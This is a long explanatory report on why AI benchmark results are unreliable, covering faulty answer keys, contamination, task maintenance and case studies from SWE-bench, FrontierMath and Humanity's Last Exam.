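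| Failures | Report whether agents reached the intended difficulty | Investigate unexpected patterns, such as constant failure on easy tasks |
| Baseline without AI | – | Report one, such as human experts |

Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to ten benchmarks. Seven had flaws that made some tasks impossible or too easy to pass, seven had flaws in grading, and all ten had gaps in what they reported.

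The empty control matters because an agent can pass some tasks by doing nothing. One of their examples is τ-bench, a customer service benchmark that includes some impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent is supposed to refuse, and the verifier checks that nothing has changed. An agent that does nothing therefore passes 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o did. A model that gave up on such a task could be the only one recorded as solving it.

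The checklist scores a whole benchmark, so its results don't show which unsolved tasks have a working reference solution. The newer standard identifies them but doesn't require a human baseline. A solution by someone working from the instructions alone would be stronger evidence that a task can be solved than the task author's solution, because it would also test whether the instructions are complete. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues say that independently written solutions would strengthen their certification. The SWE-Bench Pro V2 team used such solutions to check its repairs.

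### Continuous maintenance

These checks can go out of date. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of 46 browser tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, no longer worked because websites had changed. This lowered one agent's score on that section by 28 points.

In November 2026, Buchanan and colleagues proposed a four-step process for developers to maintain benchmarks continuously, as they do software. Terminal-Bench 2.0 had gone through human review, AI-assisted review and adversarial testing before its release, but within months users had filed more than 50 reports of defects.

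1. An AI agent gathers the task's files, records of earlier attempts and reports from users.
2. A second agent classifies any defect and drafts a repair.
3. A third agent reruns the reference solution and challenges the second agent's conclusion.
4. Human maintainers decide whether to accept the repair.

Of the 28 tasks repaired this way, 16 had instructions that did not match the verifier, 12 had stopped working properly because of outside changes such as new package versions, and 8 had problems with their environment or resources. Some had more than one fault. Every fault caused by outside changes broke the reference solution, so rerunning that solution regularly is a good way to find such faults. Finding mismatches between the instructions and the verifier still requires someone to read the task.

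Human review is also necessary because the AI agents make many mistakes. Their precision was 57.1% and their recall 71.4%, which corresponds to flagging 35 tasks, 20 of which maintainers repaired, and missing eight others that needed repair. These figures may overstate the agents' accuracy, since the process helped decide which tasks to repair.

According to Terminal-Bench (2026), the repaired version has no unsolved tasks. Buchanan and colleagues tested 19 agents on both versions. The agents' order hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958, although individual scores moved by up to 12 points. A benchmark can therefore rank models almost correctly while giving a misleading count of unsolved tasks.

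Frequent repairs make it harder to compare results over time. Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* addresses this with version numbers that show which results need updating. If a change affects what the agent sees or can use, researchers have to run the agents again. If only the verifier changes, they can regrade the saved work. Old results remain valid after minor changes, such as edits to documentation.

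For Terminal-Bench 4.0, the developers fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, two of them because every current model in the leading families solved them in all five attempts. Because tasks change between versions, a count of unsolved tasks applies only to a particular version. Regrading old attempts can give a task its first pass, and removing solved tasks raises the unsolved share even if the models stay the same.

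## Case studies of tasks solved first or only by one model

One model was the first or only one to solve some well-known tasks. For a few of them, researchers have published enough detail to help judge whether the success came from ability, luck, a better setup or prior exposure.

### A recalled parameter on SWE-bench Verified

GPT-5.2 passed 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. If all 31 are among the 82 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers found flawed, it passed 38% of them. OpenAI treats these passes as a sign that the model's training data was contaminated with the tasks, their solutions or closely related material.

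One task comes from Django, a Python framework for building websites, and asks for a way to stop a certain kind of form from creating new records. The hidden tests use a parameter called edit_only. The description doesn't explicitly require that name, so a solution that does the same job with a differently named parameter fails.

In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 described an edit_only parameter as "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". It noted that the code might predate the change and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour, and it decided to implement the parameter. Django introduced edit_only in version 4.1, and OpenAI concludes that the model had information from the release notes. A human developer who had read them would have the same advantage. The code works, but passing the tests doesn't show that GPT-5.2 could have solved the task from the description alone. Renaming the parameter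 in the tests would show how much this information helped.

OpenAI publishes the reasoning for only this task. It doesn't report how many attempts GPT-5.2 made at the 31 tasks or whether other models passed them, so the tasks can't be counted as single-model items. Some of the other 30 passes may be lucky guesses or, as noted earlier, may indicate that the reviewers were too strict.

To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had the description, the tests and the developers' fix, and it could vary its approach over 15 turns. One judge model rated how much task-specific detail each reply contained, and another checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away. All three models could reproduce some of the material:

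- GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix exactly after seeing part of one sentence from the task.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that a fix had changed, and quoted a developer's comment word for word.
- Gemini 3 Flash recalled the new pattern for checking usernames when it had only the task's ID.

Exposure of this kind can produce lone successes that look like luck or specialisation. If each of eight models had independently memorised the missing detail for 5% of a set of otherwise impossible tasks, exactly one model would pass 28% of them, the same share as in the earlier example of pure luck. Unlike lucky successes, these would recur in every rerun.

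### GPT-5 Pro's repeated success on FrontierMath

In October 2025, GPT-5 Pro solved one FrontierMath Tier 4 problem that no other model had solved, and it did so in both of its runs. The first run was on the ChatGPT website, with web search and code execution, and Epoch AI graded the answers by hand. The second used Epoch AI's usual harness. The prompt published in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* offers the model Python but no web search, so GPT-5 Pro probably didn't need to find anything online to solve the problem.

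The repetition is also hard to explain by luck. Before these tests, models had solved eight of the 48 problems. GPT-5 Pro solved one of the remaining 40 in each run, the same one each time. If all 40 had been equally likely to be solved by luck, the chance of a match would have been 1 in 40.

Prior exposure is harder to rule out for this problem. OpenAI has 28 of the 48 problems with their solutions, Epoch AI holds out the other 20, and Epoch AI doesn't say which set this problem belongs to. Over its two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 held-out problems (25%) and three of the 28 that OpenAI has (11%), which gives no sign that access helped.

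In January 2026, Epoch AI found that its grader had been rejecting correct answers to another Tier 4 problem. After regrading old runs, it credited the problem to GPT-5 Pro and four configurations of GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 came out after October, so with a working grader, GPT-5 Pro would apparently have been the only model in October to have solved this problem too. If GPT-5 Pro solved it in only one of its runs, the chance of a match in the calculation above rises to 1 in 20.

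GPT-5.2 Pro probably matched the original success a few months later. When Epoch AI tested it in January, it solved 11 of the 13 problems that any model had solved before, though the results don't list them individually. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* later reported that Fable 5 scored 88% on a new version of Tier 4. Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed seven for that version, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026).

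### Valid answers by unintended methods

FrontierMath's grader checks only the final answer, so a model can be the first to solve a problem without doing the mathematics the problem's author intended. GPT-5.4 Pro was the first to solve one Tier 4 problem, but Epoch AI's preliminary analysis suggests that it found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The author hadn't known about the preprint. Finding and applying such a preprint is a useful research skill, but it is different from deriving the result.

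Jay Pantone, a mathematician who studies counting problems, wrote two problems. GPT-5 was the first model to solve one of them, and GPT-5.1 was the first to solve the other. GPT-5.2 Pro later solved both. Pantone judged its solutions valid but noted that both used numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended.

Changing a problem is one way to check whether a model solved it with a shortcut. After GPT-5.2 Pro solved a problem by Joel Hass, who works on geometry and topology, Hass proposed a harder version. The model solved that too, which is better evidence of understanding than solving the original again would have been.

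### The first solution on FrontierMath: Open Problems

FrontierMath: Open Problems is a separate benchmark of research questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer. Epoch AI's launch post, *FrontierMath*, states that a computer program can check a proposed solution to each question, although nobody knew a solution when the benchmark came out.

In March 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro became the first model to solve one of these problems. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* credits Kevin Barreto and Liam Price with obtaining the solution from the model. Geby Jaff obtained another solution shortly afterwards. The problem comes from a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson, who had tried several times since then to solve it. Brian guessed that an expert would need one to three months to solve it.

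A hypergraph is a set of points together with some groups of those points. The problem is to build a hypergraph with as many points as possible, each in at least one group, so that for any selection of groups, at most n points lie in exactly one selected group.

For n = 2, the groups {1, 2} and {2, 3} allow three points. Choosing either group gives a count of two, and so does choosing both, because point 2 lies in both groups and isn't counted. An existing formula guarantees 3 points for n = 2 and 43 for n = 15. A solution had to be an algorithm that beats the formula by a constant factor, starting no later than n = 15.

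A program can test such an algorithm only for particular values of n, so passing the tests is strong evidence, but not proof, that the algorithm works for every n. Brian confirmed GPT-5.4 Pro's solution, and *FrontierMath Ramsey Hypergraphs in Lean* has since formalized the result so that a proof checker can verify it.

Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* reports that Epoch AI ran six other models on the problem, four times each, in a new harness.

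| Model | Successes in four attempts |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 Thinking | 0 |

GPT-5.4 Pro was therefore the first model to solve the problem, but it wasn't the only model of its time that could. Epoch AI didn't check whether the other three successful models could also write a self-contained proof of the general result.

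The difference between the top three models and the bottom three is probably real. If every attempt had the same chance of success, all five successes would fall among the top three models' 12 attempts only 1.9% of the time. But four failures are too few to reveal much about any one model, since GPT-5.2 could fail four times in a row with a pass rate as high as 53%. The table also doesn't support ranking GPT-5.4 above Opus 4.6.

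The same model can fail in one setting and succeed in another. GPT-5.4 Pro had solved none of the benchmark's problems when Epoch AI tested it earlier. Barreto and Price published the conversation in which it solved the problem, but the number of attempts by everyone who tried it is unknown.

A reader of Epoch AI's announcement compared the result to Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's cues. On this view, the people who found the right prompts deserve much of the credit. The later successes in Epoch AI's harness answer most of this objection because they came from a standard test setup rather than a conversation with Barreto and Price.

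### Choosing what counts as a first solution

The hypergraph result counts as the first AI solution partly because of decisions about which problems belong on the list. According to the *FrontierMath* changelog, Epoch AI removed another problem that has an AI-generated solution on 5 March 2026, because no solution to it would have been publishable in its own right. On 31 July it also removed the hypergraph problem, because it decided in hindsight that the problem wasn't notable enough. Brian had rated the problem "moderately interesting" in advance and called the solution exciting.

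Credit can also be hard to divide between people and models. In August, researchers working with AI solved a famous problem about the Mathieu group M23, a particular system of symmetries. Epoch AI first marked it as solved by humans, because one of the researchers thought it practically impossible to separate the human and AI contributions clearly. In September, Epoch AI introduced a third label, "human + AI", for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI but that AI did not solve on its own.

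By design, the benchmark doesn't produce a score for comparing models. Epoch AI planned to remove problems once someone solved them, because later models could look up the published solution. Since June 2026, it has also not displayed failed AI attempts on the website. The record therefore shows that AI can solve some problems of a given importance, but not how often each model fails.

### A fixed list with machine-checked proofs

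Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* aims to measure AI's success on open problems under controlled conditions. It starts from a 2026 lecture in which the mathematician Terence Tao complained that developers announce AI's mathematical successes but not its failures. If a company tries thousands of problems and publishes only the solved ones, nobody else can calculate its success rate. Tao made three other complaints, and Adamczewski and Bloom added a fifth.

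| Complaint | How the benchmark addresses it |
|---|---|
| Developers don't announce failures | A fixed list of 68 conjectures, with results for all of them |
| The number of attempts and their cost are often secret | One attempt each, with limits of $300 and 72 hours |
| People may have guided the model | Models work alone in a published harness |
| The solution may already exist in the literature | Nobody had published a solution as of August 2026 |
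| Developers don't test different models on the same problems | Every model gets the same problems and conditions |

Bloom runs a website that catalogues the problems posed by Paul Erdős, a prolific twentieth-century mathematician. He chose the 68 conjectures from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. Any solution had to be one that would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human had produced it.

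Each conjecture is a statement in Lean, and the model can solve it by proving either the statement or its negation. As on AutoformBench, a separate program checks the finished proof, which avoids the disagreements between AI judges described earlier. The model has no internet access, but it can search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier.

The proof checker ensures that a reported success is real. Because the list is fixed, failures are counted too, so the result is 2 successes out of 68 rather than 2 out of an unknown number.

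Of the five models tested, only GPT-6 Astra solved any problems. It disproved one conjecture for $218 and proved another for $247, giving it a score of 3%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 all scored zero.

Astra proved conjecture 126 in Bloom's catalogue. The conjecture concerns the sums of every pair of numbers in a set of n different whole numbers, and how many distinct primes divide at least one of those sums. For 1, 2 and 3, the sums are 3, 4 and 5, and the primes are 2, 3 and 5. In 1934, Erdős and Paul Turán showed that the number of primes grows at least as fast as the logarithm of n. Erdős later asked for a proof that it grows faster than that. Astra proved that it grows at least as fast as the square root of n.

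### The budget error

Astra's budget was effectively larger than the other models'. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices, so the harness charged it at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which were about half the real ones. At the real rates, Astra's failed attempts cost $545 to $572 each.

Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs and counted only solutions that cost $300 or less. This removed one success, a $405 disproof of problem 1. The correction isn't perfect, because Astra had access to a display of its remaining budget and may have paced its work accordingly. When it had actually spent $300, the display still showed about $140 left. With an accurate display, it might have worked faster and solved more problems within the limit, or it might have abandoned a promising approach.

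### Repeating Astra's successes

Adamczewski and Bloom also made further attempts with Astra, some with larger budgets or different agent setups. The table includes the original run.

| Problem | Result | Successes | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
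| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

These attempts brought the total to five solved conjectures but cost over $220,000, or more than $44,000 per solved conjecture, compared with about $10,000 for each of the two solved in the benchmark run. Of the other 63 conjectures, 56 remained unsolved after two to five attempts each. Even after five failures, Astra's true pass rate on a conjecture could be as high as 45%.

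The repeats are much stronger evidence for Astra than its score is. In the scores, Astra solved two problems that any given rival missed, and the rival solved none that Astra missed. Even if two models were equally good, the same model would solve both such problems half the time.

Problem 74 gives better evidence. Excluding the run that first drew attention to it, Astra succeeded in all five further attempts, while the other four models failed once each. If all nine attempts had the same chance of success, the five successes would all be Astra's in 1 of 126 cases. The larger budgets don't explain the result either, since each of Astra's successes on this problem cost less than $300. But this compares Astra with the other four models as a group, and we can infer almost nothing from one failure about how any one of them would do on a second try.

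After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom believe that the six disproofs of problem 74 use three distinct arguments, and that the four proofs of problem 126 also use three. The two disproofs of problem 1 appear to be essentially the same.

A conjecture may remain unsolved more because its proof is hard to write in Lean than because models lack mathematical ideas. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an earlier OpenAI result on distances between points. The written proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof relied on. A model that found such a proof could easily run out of money before finishing the Lean version.

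### The tally by October

By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved. Astra had solved five in the attempts reported in September. In October, OpenAI released over 700 proofs, which solved many of the 17. The list includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, so it isn't a score for any model.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes how much OpenAI disclosed about that release. OpenAI reported full or partial solutions to 372 of about 4,000 problems, a success rate of roughly 9%. This partly answers Tao's complaint about hidden failures. However, OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the results, and 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof.

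Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result used $100 to $1,000 of computing. Epoch AI's $300 limit falls within that range, so a larger budget may not be the main reason for the new solutions. A stronger model or the freedom to write a proof without formalising it could account for them. Nobody has tested these explanations separately.

### What one success means for risk

Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls the best AI results in mathematics an existence proof, because they show that AI can make major contributions but not how often it does. The same reasoning applies to tests for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into a computer network. One genuine success in a realistic test shows that the model can complete the whole task under those conditions, whatever its average score.

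A model's low reliability offers limited protection against someone who can keep trying. If a model succeeds in one attempt out of ten, the chance of at least one success is 65% in ten independent attempts and 96% in 30. Relying on repeated attempts assumes that the user can recognise a success and that failures don't harm the user's plans. The second assumption may not hold for a break-in, because a failed attempt can alert the defenders, whereas a failed proof only costs money.

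Ranking models takes more evidence than a single success. Suppose model A completes a dangerous task once in ten attempts and model B never does in ten. If the models were equally capable, a single success would be as likely to come from B as from A, so the result gives no reason to think A is more dangerous. If B still had no successes, A would need at least five in ten attempts before the chance of equally capable models producing such a lopsided result, in either direction, dropped below 5%.

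Even a clear lead may come from the harness rather than the model. First Proof (2026) gave five AI systems the same ten research problems, with 24 hours each and no human help. A harness called ProofCouncil solved nine, while its underlying model, GPT-6 Astra, solved seven when tested directly. ProofCouncil cost $1,888 and the direct test cost $36. Each problem was solved by at least one system, so another system solved the one that ProofCouncil missed.

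## What later happened to questions no model had solved

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that about 20% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 of FrontierMath were sound but too hard for then-current models, and it treated another 10% as faulty. Epoch AI has since audited the whole benchmark and tested newer models on a corrected version, so we can check both figures. Humanity's Last Exam, whose organisers accepted only questions that models had failed, has a similar history.

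### The audit of FrontierMath

An estimated error rate of 10% looked cautious in 2025. Reviewers commissioned by Epoch AI to take a second look at a random sample of problems found errors in about 5% of them. At the time of the estimate, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* (2026) reports that by 11 May 2026 an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid and promised a full human review. Version 2 followed on 12 June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists the changes.

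| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |
| Share with errors | 43% | 38% | 42% |

The error rate was therefore about four times what Epoch AI had assumed and eight times what the second reviews had suggested. A typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours to solve, and the hardest take days, so a reviewer can easily overlook a small mistake in the answer.

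Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as small but critical. It reports that all the models score higher on version 2 but rank in a similar order. Claude Fable 5 came first, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. Epoch AI's release does not break down the errors by whether any model had already solved the problem, so we don't know how many of the unsolved problems were faulty.

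### Corrected problems and better models

Scores rose partly because Epoch AI corrected the problems and partly because newer models were better. Separating the two causes requires scores for the same model on both versions of the benchmark. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy Digital Applied, gives some of these scores for Tier 4, though it relies partly on a secondary leaderboard.

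| System | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 35.4% | 72.5% |
| Google's AI co-mathematician | 48% | 75.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 87.8% |

Fable 5 scored 52.4 points higher on version 2 than GPT-5.5 did on version 1. GPT-5.5's own score rose 37.1 points between the two versions, which is 71% of that difference. The remaining 15.3 points are Fable 5's lead over GPT-5.5 on version 2.

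Correction may not explain all of the 37.1 points. GPT-5.5's scores correspond to 17 of the 48 private problems in version 1 and 29 or 30 of the 41 in version 2, so it solved at least 12 more. Epoch AI corrected only 12 Tier 4 problems. Correction could explain the whole gain only if GPT-5.5 had failed all 12 before, solved all 12 afterwards, and solved none of the seven that Epoch AI removed. Some of the gain probably came from ordinary variation between runs or from different settings. The co-mathematician gained only eight problems, from 23 to 31, so correction could explain its whole gain even if it still failed some of the corrected problems. However, its first run was not subject to the computing limits applied to other models.

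Digital Applied gives no such pair of scores for Tiers 1–3, but we can work out how much of the rise correction could explain, at most and at least. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on version 1, or about 145 of the 290 private problems. If the private problems had the same error rate as the rest, about 166 of them were sound. If all 145 of GPT-5.4 Pro's passes were on sound problems, it had already solved 87% of those, the same as Fable 5's score on version 2. Correction could then explain the entire rise from 50% to 87%. If GPT-5.4 Pro did equally well on sound and faulty problems, correction would explain none of it.

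*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner measurement. For the study, experts reviewed all 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, which covers the theory of condensed matter such as magnets and superconductors. They repaired 29, for example by stating a missing assumption or correcting the reference answer, and removed one. The researchers used the same grader before and after the repairs and averaged each model's score over four attempts.

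| Model | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53.5% | 85.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 61.5% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.5% | 78.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 45.0% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27.5% | 54.6% |

The repairs added between 16 and 32 points to the models' scores. Kimi K3, which had led by only half a point, fell from first place to third, and the other five models kept their order.

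### The 2025 estimate after the audit

Epoch AI's estimate was about the models of October 2025, so Fable 5's success doesn't refute it. The estimate implied that 58 of the 290 private problems were sound but that those models couldn't solve them. Fable 5, a newer model, failed only about 37 of the 285 private problems in version 2, so if the estimate was right, it solved at least 21 of those 58. Giving GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent many attempts at the corrected problems would test the estimate directly, but Epoch AI's release includes no such results.

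The audit undermines the 20% estimate, which came from subtracting the estimated cap of 70% and an assumed 10% of faulty problems from 100%. With the actual error rate of 43%, the same subtraction gives −13%. The method assumes that models can't pass faulty problems, so either they could pass some of them or the true cap was lower than 70%.

The figure of 58 can be correct only if models had solved many of the faulty problems. In October 2025, 125 of the 290 private problems were unsolved. If 58 of those were sound and out of reach, at most 67 were faulty. About 124 of the 290 were faulty in total, so models must have solved at least 57 of the faulty ones, or 46%. That seems high for problems with critical errors, given that models had solved 57% of all the problems. If models had solved a smaller share of the faulty problems, fewer than 58 sound problems were out of reach, and the 20% figure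 was too high even for the models available then.

The audit also weakens the evidence from the ten randomly chosen problems that GPT-5 failed 132 times each. If faulty problems were spread evenly, about four of those ten were faulty, and more attempts at those four may have been pointless.

On version 2, Fable 5 also met Epoch AI's projection of a 70% score in the first half of 2026, with 18 days to spare. A 70% score may have been impossible on version 1. If correct answers to every faulty problem were marked wrong, a perfect model would have scored 57%.

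### The filter behind Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents 2,500 questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, created the benchmark with Scale AI. According to Epoch AI, nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions and competed for a share of $500,000.

The organisers tried each proposed question on several leading models and rejected it if the models answered correctly. They logged more than 70,000 attempts, which left about 13,000 questions for human experts to review.

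This filter keeps questions that are too hard for the models, but it also keeps questions with a wrong answer key, because a model that answers one of those correctly is marked wrong. Suppose the 70,000 attempts were all separate questions and 5% of them, or 3,500, had wrong keys. If the models "failed" all 3,500, these would make up 27% of the 13,000 questions that survived the filter. Expert review should then have removed some of them.

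As with the failed coding tasks, the share of faulty items rises as models improve. If the models had been good enough to eliminate all but 3,500 of the sound questions, half of the remaining questions would have had wrong answer keys, even with contributors no more careless than before. The filter can also keep contributors from noticing their own mistakes, because a contributor who had miscalculated would see every model disagree and could easily take this as a sign of a good question.

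### Audits of the exam's answers

Four audits have found many faulty questions. In 2025, FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong, as Ansari and colleagues note.

*HLE-Verified* (2026) covers all 2,500 HLE questions. It revised 1,143, left 689 as uncertain and accepted the other 668 unchanged. Some revisions fixed things like formatting errors and gaps in the written solutions, so 1,143 is not a count of wrong answers. Models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the revised benchmark, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original problem or answer was wrong. If the whole gain came from those questions, they would make up about a quarter of the benchmark.

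*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that a close review of 99 physics questions found 16 reference answers that were wrong or physically impossible. The researchers also dropped questions that had more than one defensible answer. One of these used a metal fatigue formula that requires a maximum number of load cycles. The answer key assumed 10 million, but one million is an equally standard choice.

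Ansari and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol up to five attempts at each of the exam's 202 text-only physics questions, and it failed 98 of them every time. Physics PhD students then reviewed the 98 failures.

| Cause of failure | Questions |
|---|---|
| Faulty question or reference answer | 86 |
| Grader rejected a correct answer | 4 |
| Model was wrong | 8 |

In one faulty question, four stars appear in different positions to two observers, and the model has to find the ratio of 1 − cos θ for two of the angles between the stars. The answer key gives −√2, which is impossible because 1 − cos θ is never negative. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the correct answer, 2 − √2.

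The 86 faulty questions are 88% of the failures but 43% of all 202 questions. Even 43% is much higher than the 16% in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, probably because Ansari and colleagues also counted questions that were ambiguous or missing assumptions. Two reviewers examined 84 of the 98 failures and disagreed on 24, which a third reviewer settled. The reviewers could see an AI-generated assessment, which may have influenced them.

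Removing the 86 questions raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average score from 47.3% to 78.7%. Part of this increase was inevitable, because the auditors had looked only at that model's failures. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose less, from 41.0% to 64.9%.

The remaining failures are more informative about the models. GPT-5.6 Sol gave at most one correct answer in four attempts on 19 of the 116 remaining questions. One of the 19 required adding three symmetry factors, which are numbers used in particle physics calculations. In all four attempts, the model found the right factors (48, 16 and 128) but added their reciprocals, giving 35/384 instead of 192.

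### The rise from 8% to 74.2%

The best score in the exam's original paper was 8%. Later models have scored much higher, but on different versions of the test.

| Time | Score | Model | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 8% | Best model in the original paper | Full set |
| May 2026 | 46.4% | Best on Scale AI's leaderboard | No tools |
| Mid-2026 | 55.5% | Claude Fable 5 | 2,158 text-only questions |
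| November 2026 | 74.2% | Claude Fable 5.2 | With tools |

The second score comes from Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam* and the third from Artificial Analysis. Anthropic reported the last one in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Zoom complains in *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* that people often mix up scores for the full and text-only sets, and that many leaderboards leave out models with tools. The 19-point difference between the last two rows reflects a newer model, the use of tools, and possibly a different set of questions, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

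The questions have changed too. In April 2025, the organisers used AI search tools to look for questions that a web search could answer. Scale AI says people then checked these questions by hand, removed those with easily found answers and replaced some of them from a reserve pool.

Faulty answer keys also limit how high a model can score by answering correctly. If a quarter of the keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 75%, so Fable 5.2's 74.2% may be close to the maximum. FutureHouse estimated a 30% error rate for chemistry and biology. If that rate applied to the whole exam, the maximum would be 70%, and Fable 5.2 must have matched some wrong keys. It could have made the same mistake as a question's author or seen the published answer. The error rate across the whole exam may also be below 30%.

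The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI have since released HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* says the two organizations cleaned and refined the original questions with input from research communities. Half of the new set tests reasoning and half tests knowledge.

Artificial Analysis runs HLE-Diamond without tools. Models that can't process images receive only the text of the 272 questions that include an image but are still scored on all 1,000 questions, so such a model could score at most 72.8% if it failed all 272. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% in October 2026, according to *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5*. That score isn't comparable with scores on the original exam, because cleaning the questions should raise scores and a different selection could raise or lower them.

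### Other changes between tests

If a new model solves a previously unsolved problem and the verifier is sound, the problem was solvable all along, which the earlier results alone couldn't show. Researchers can use such successes to measure progress only if they keep the rest of the test the same.

Even letting a model process more text can change the result. Before its 32 runs of GPT-5, Epoch AI raised the limit to ten times the usual amount, and GPT-5's score on Tiers 1–3 rose from 25% to 29%. It had exceeded the old limit on only 3% of the problems, so at least some of the gain must have come from chance or from the model spreading its work differently.

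Changes to the grading can have a much larger effect. Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.3% on CritPt, a set of 70 research-level physics challenges. Ansari and colleagues didn't have the official answers, so experts derived their own for 56 of the challenges. The model scored 82.6% on those 56, even before any questions were repaired. The choice of challenges can't explain this, because a model that solved 32.3% of 70 would score at most about 40% on any 56 of them. The reference answers, the grader and possibly the model's tools also differed, and the official results aren't detailed enough to separate their effects.

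Removing solved problems from a benchmark makes models appear to get worse. Artificial Analysis now uses a hard subset of a revised CritPt, which leaves out 30 of the 70 problems because seven leading models solved them in all five attempts. A model that solves those 30 and half of the other 40 would score 71% on the full set but 50% on the hard subset.

Leaked answers are harder to detect, because a memorized answer looks the same as one the model worked out. The questions and answers in Humanity's Last Exam are public, so newer models may have been trained on them, and models with web access may find them during the test. Researchers could check for leaks with questions whose answer keys they know are wrong. If a model answered −√2 to the question about the stars, it probably got that answer from the key, because it is unlikely to make the same arithmetic mistake by chance.
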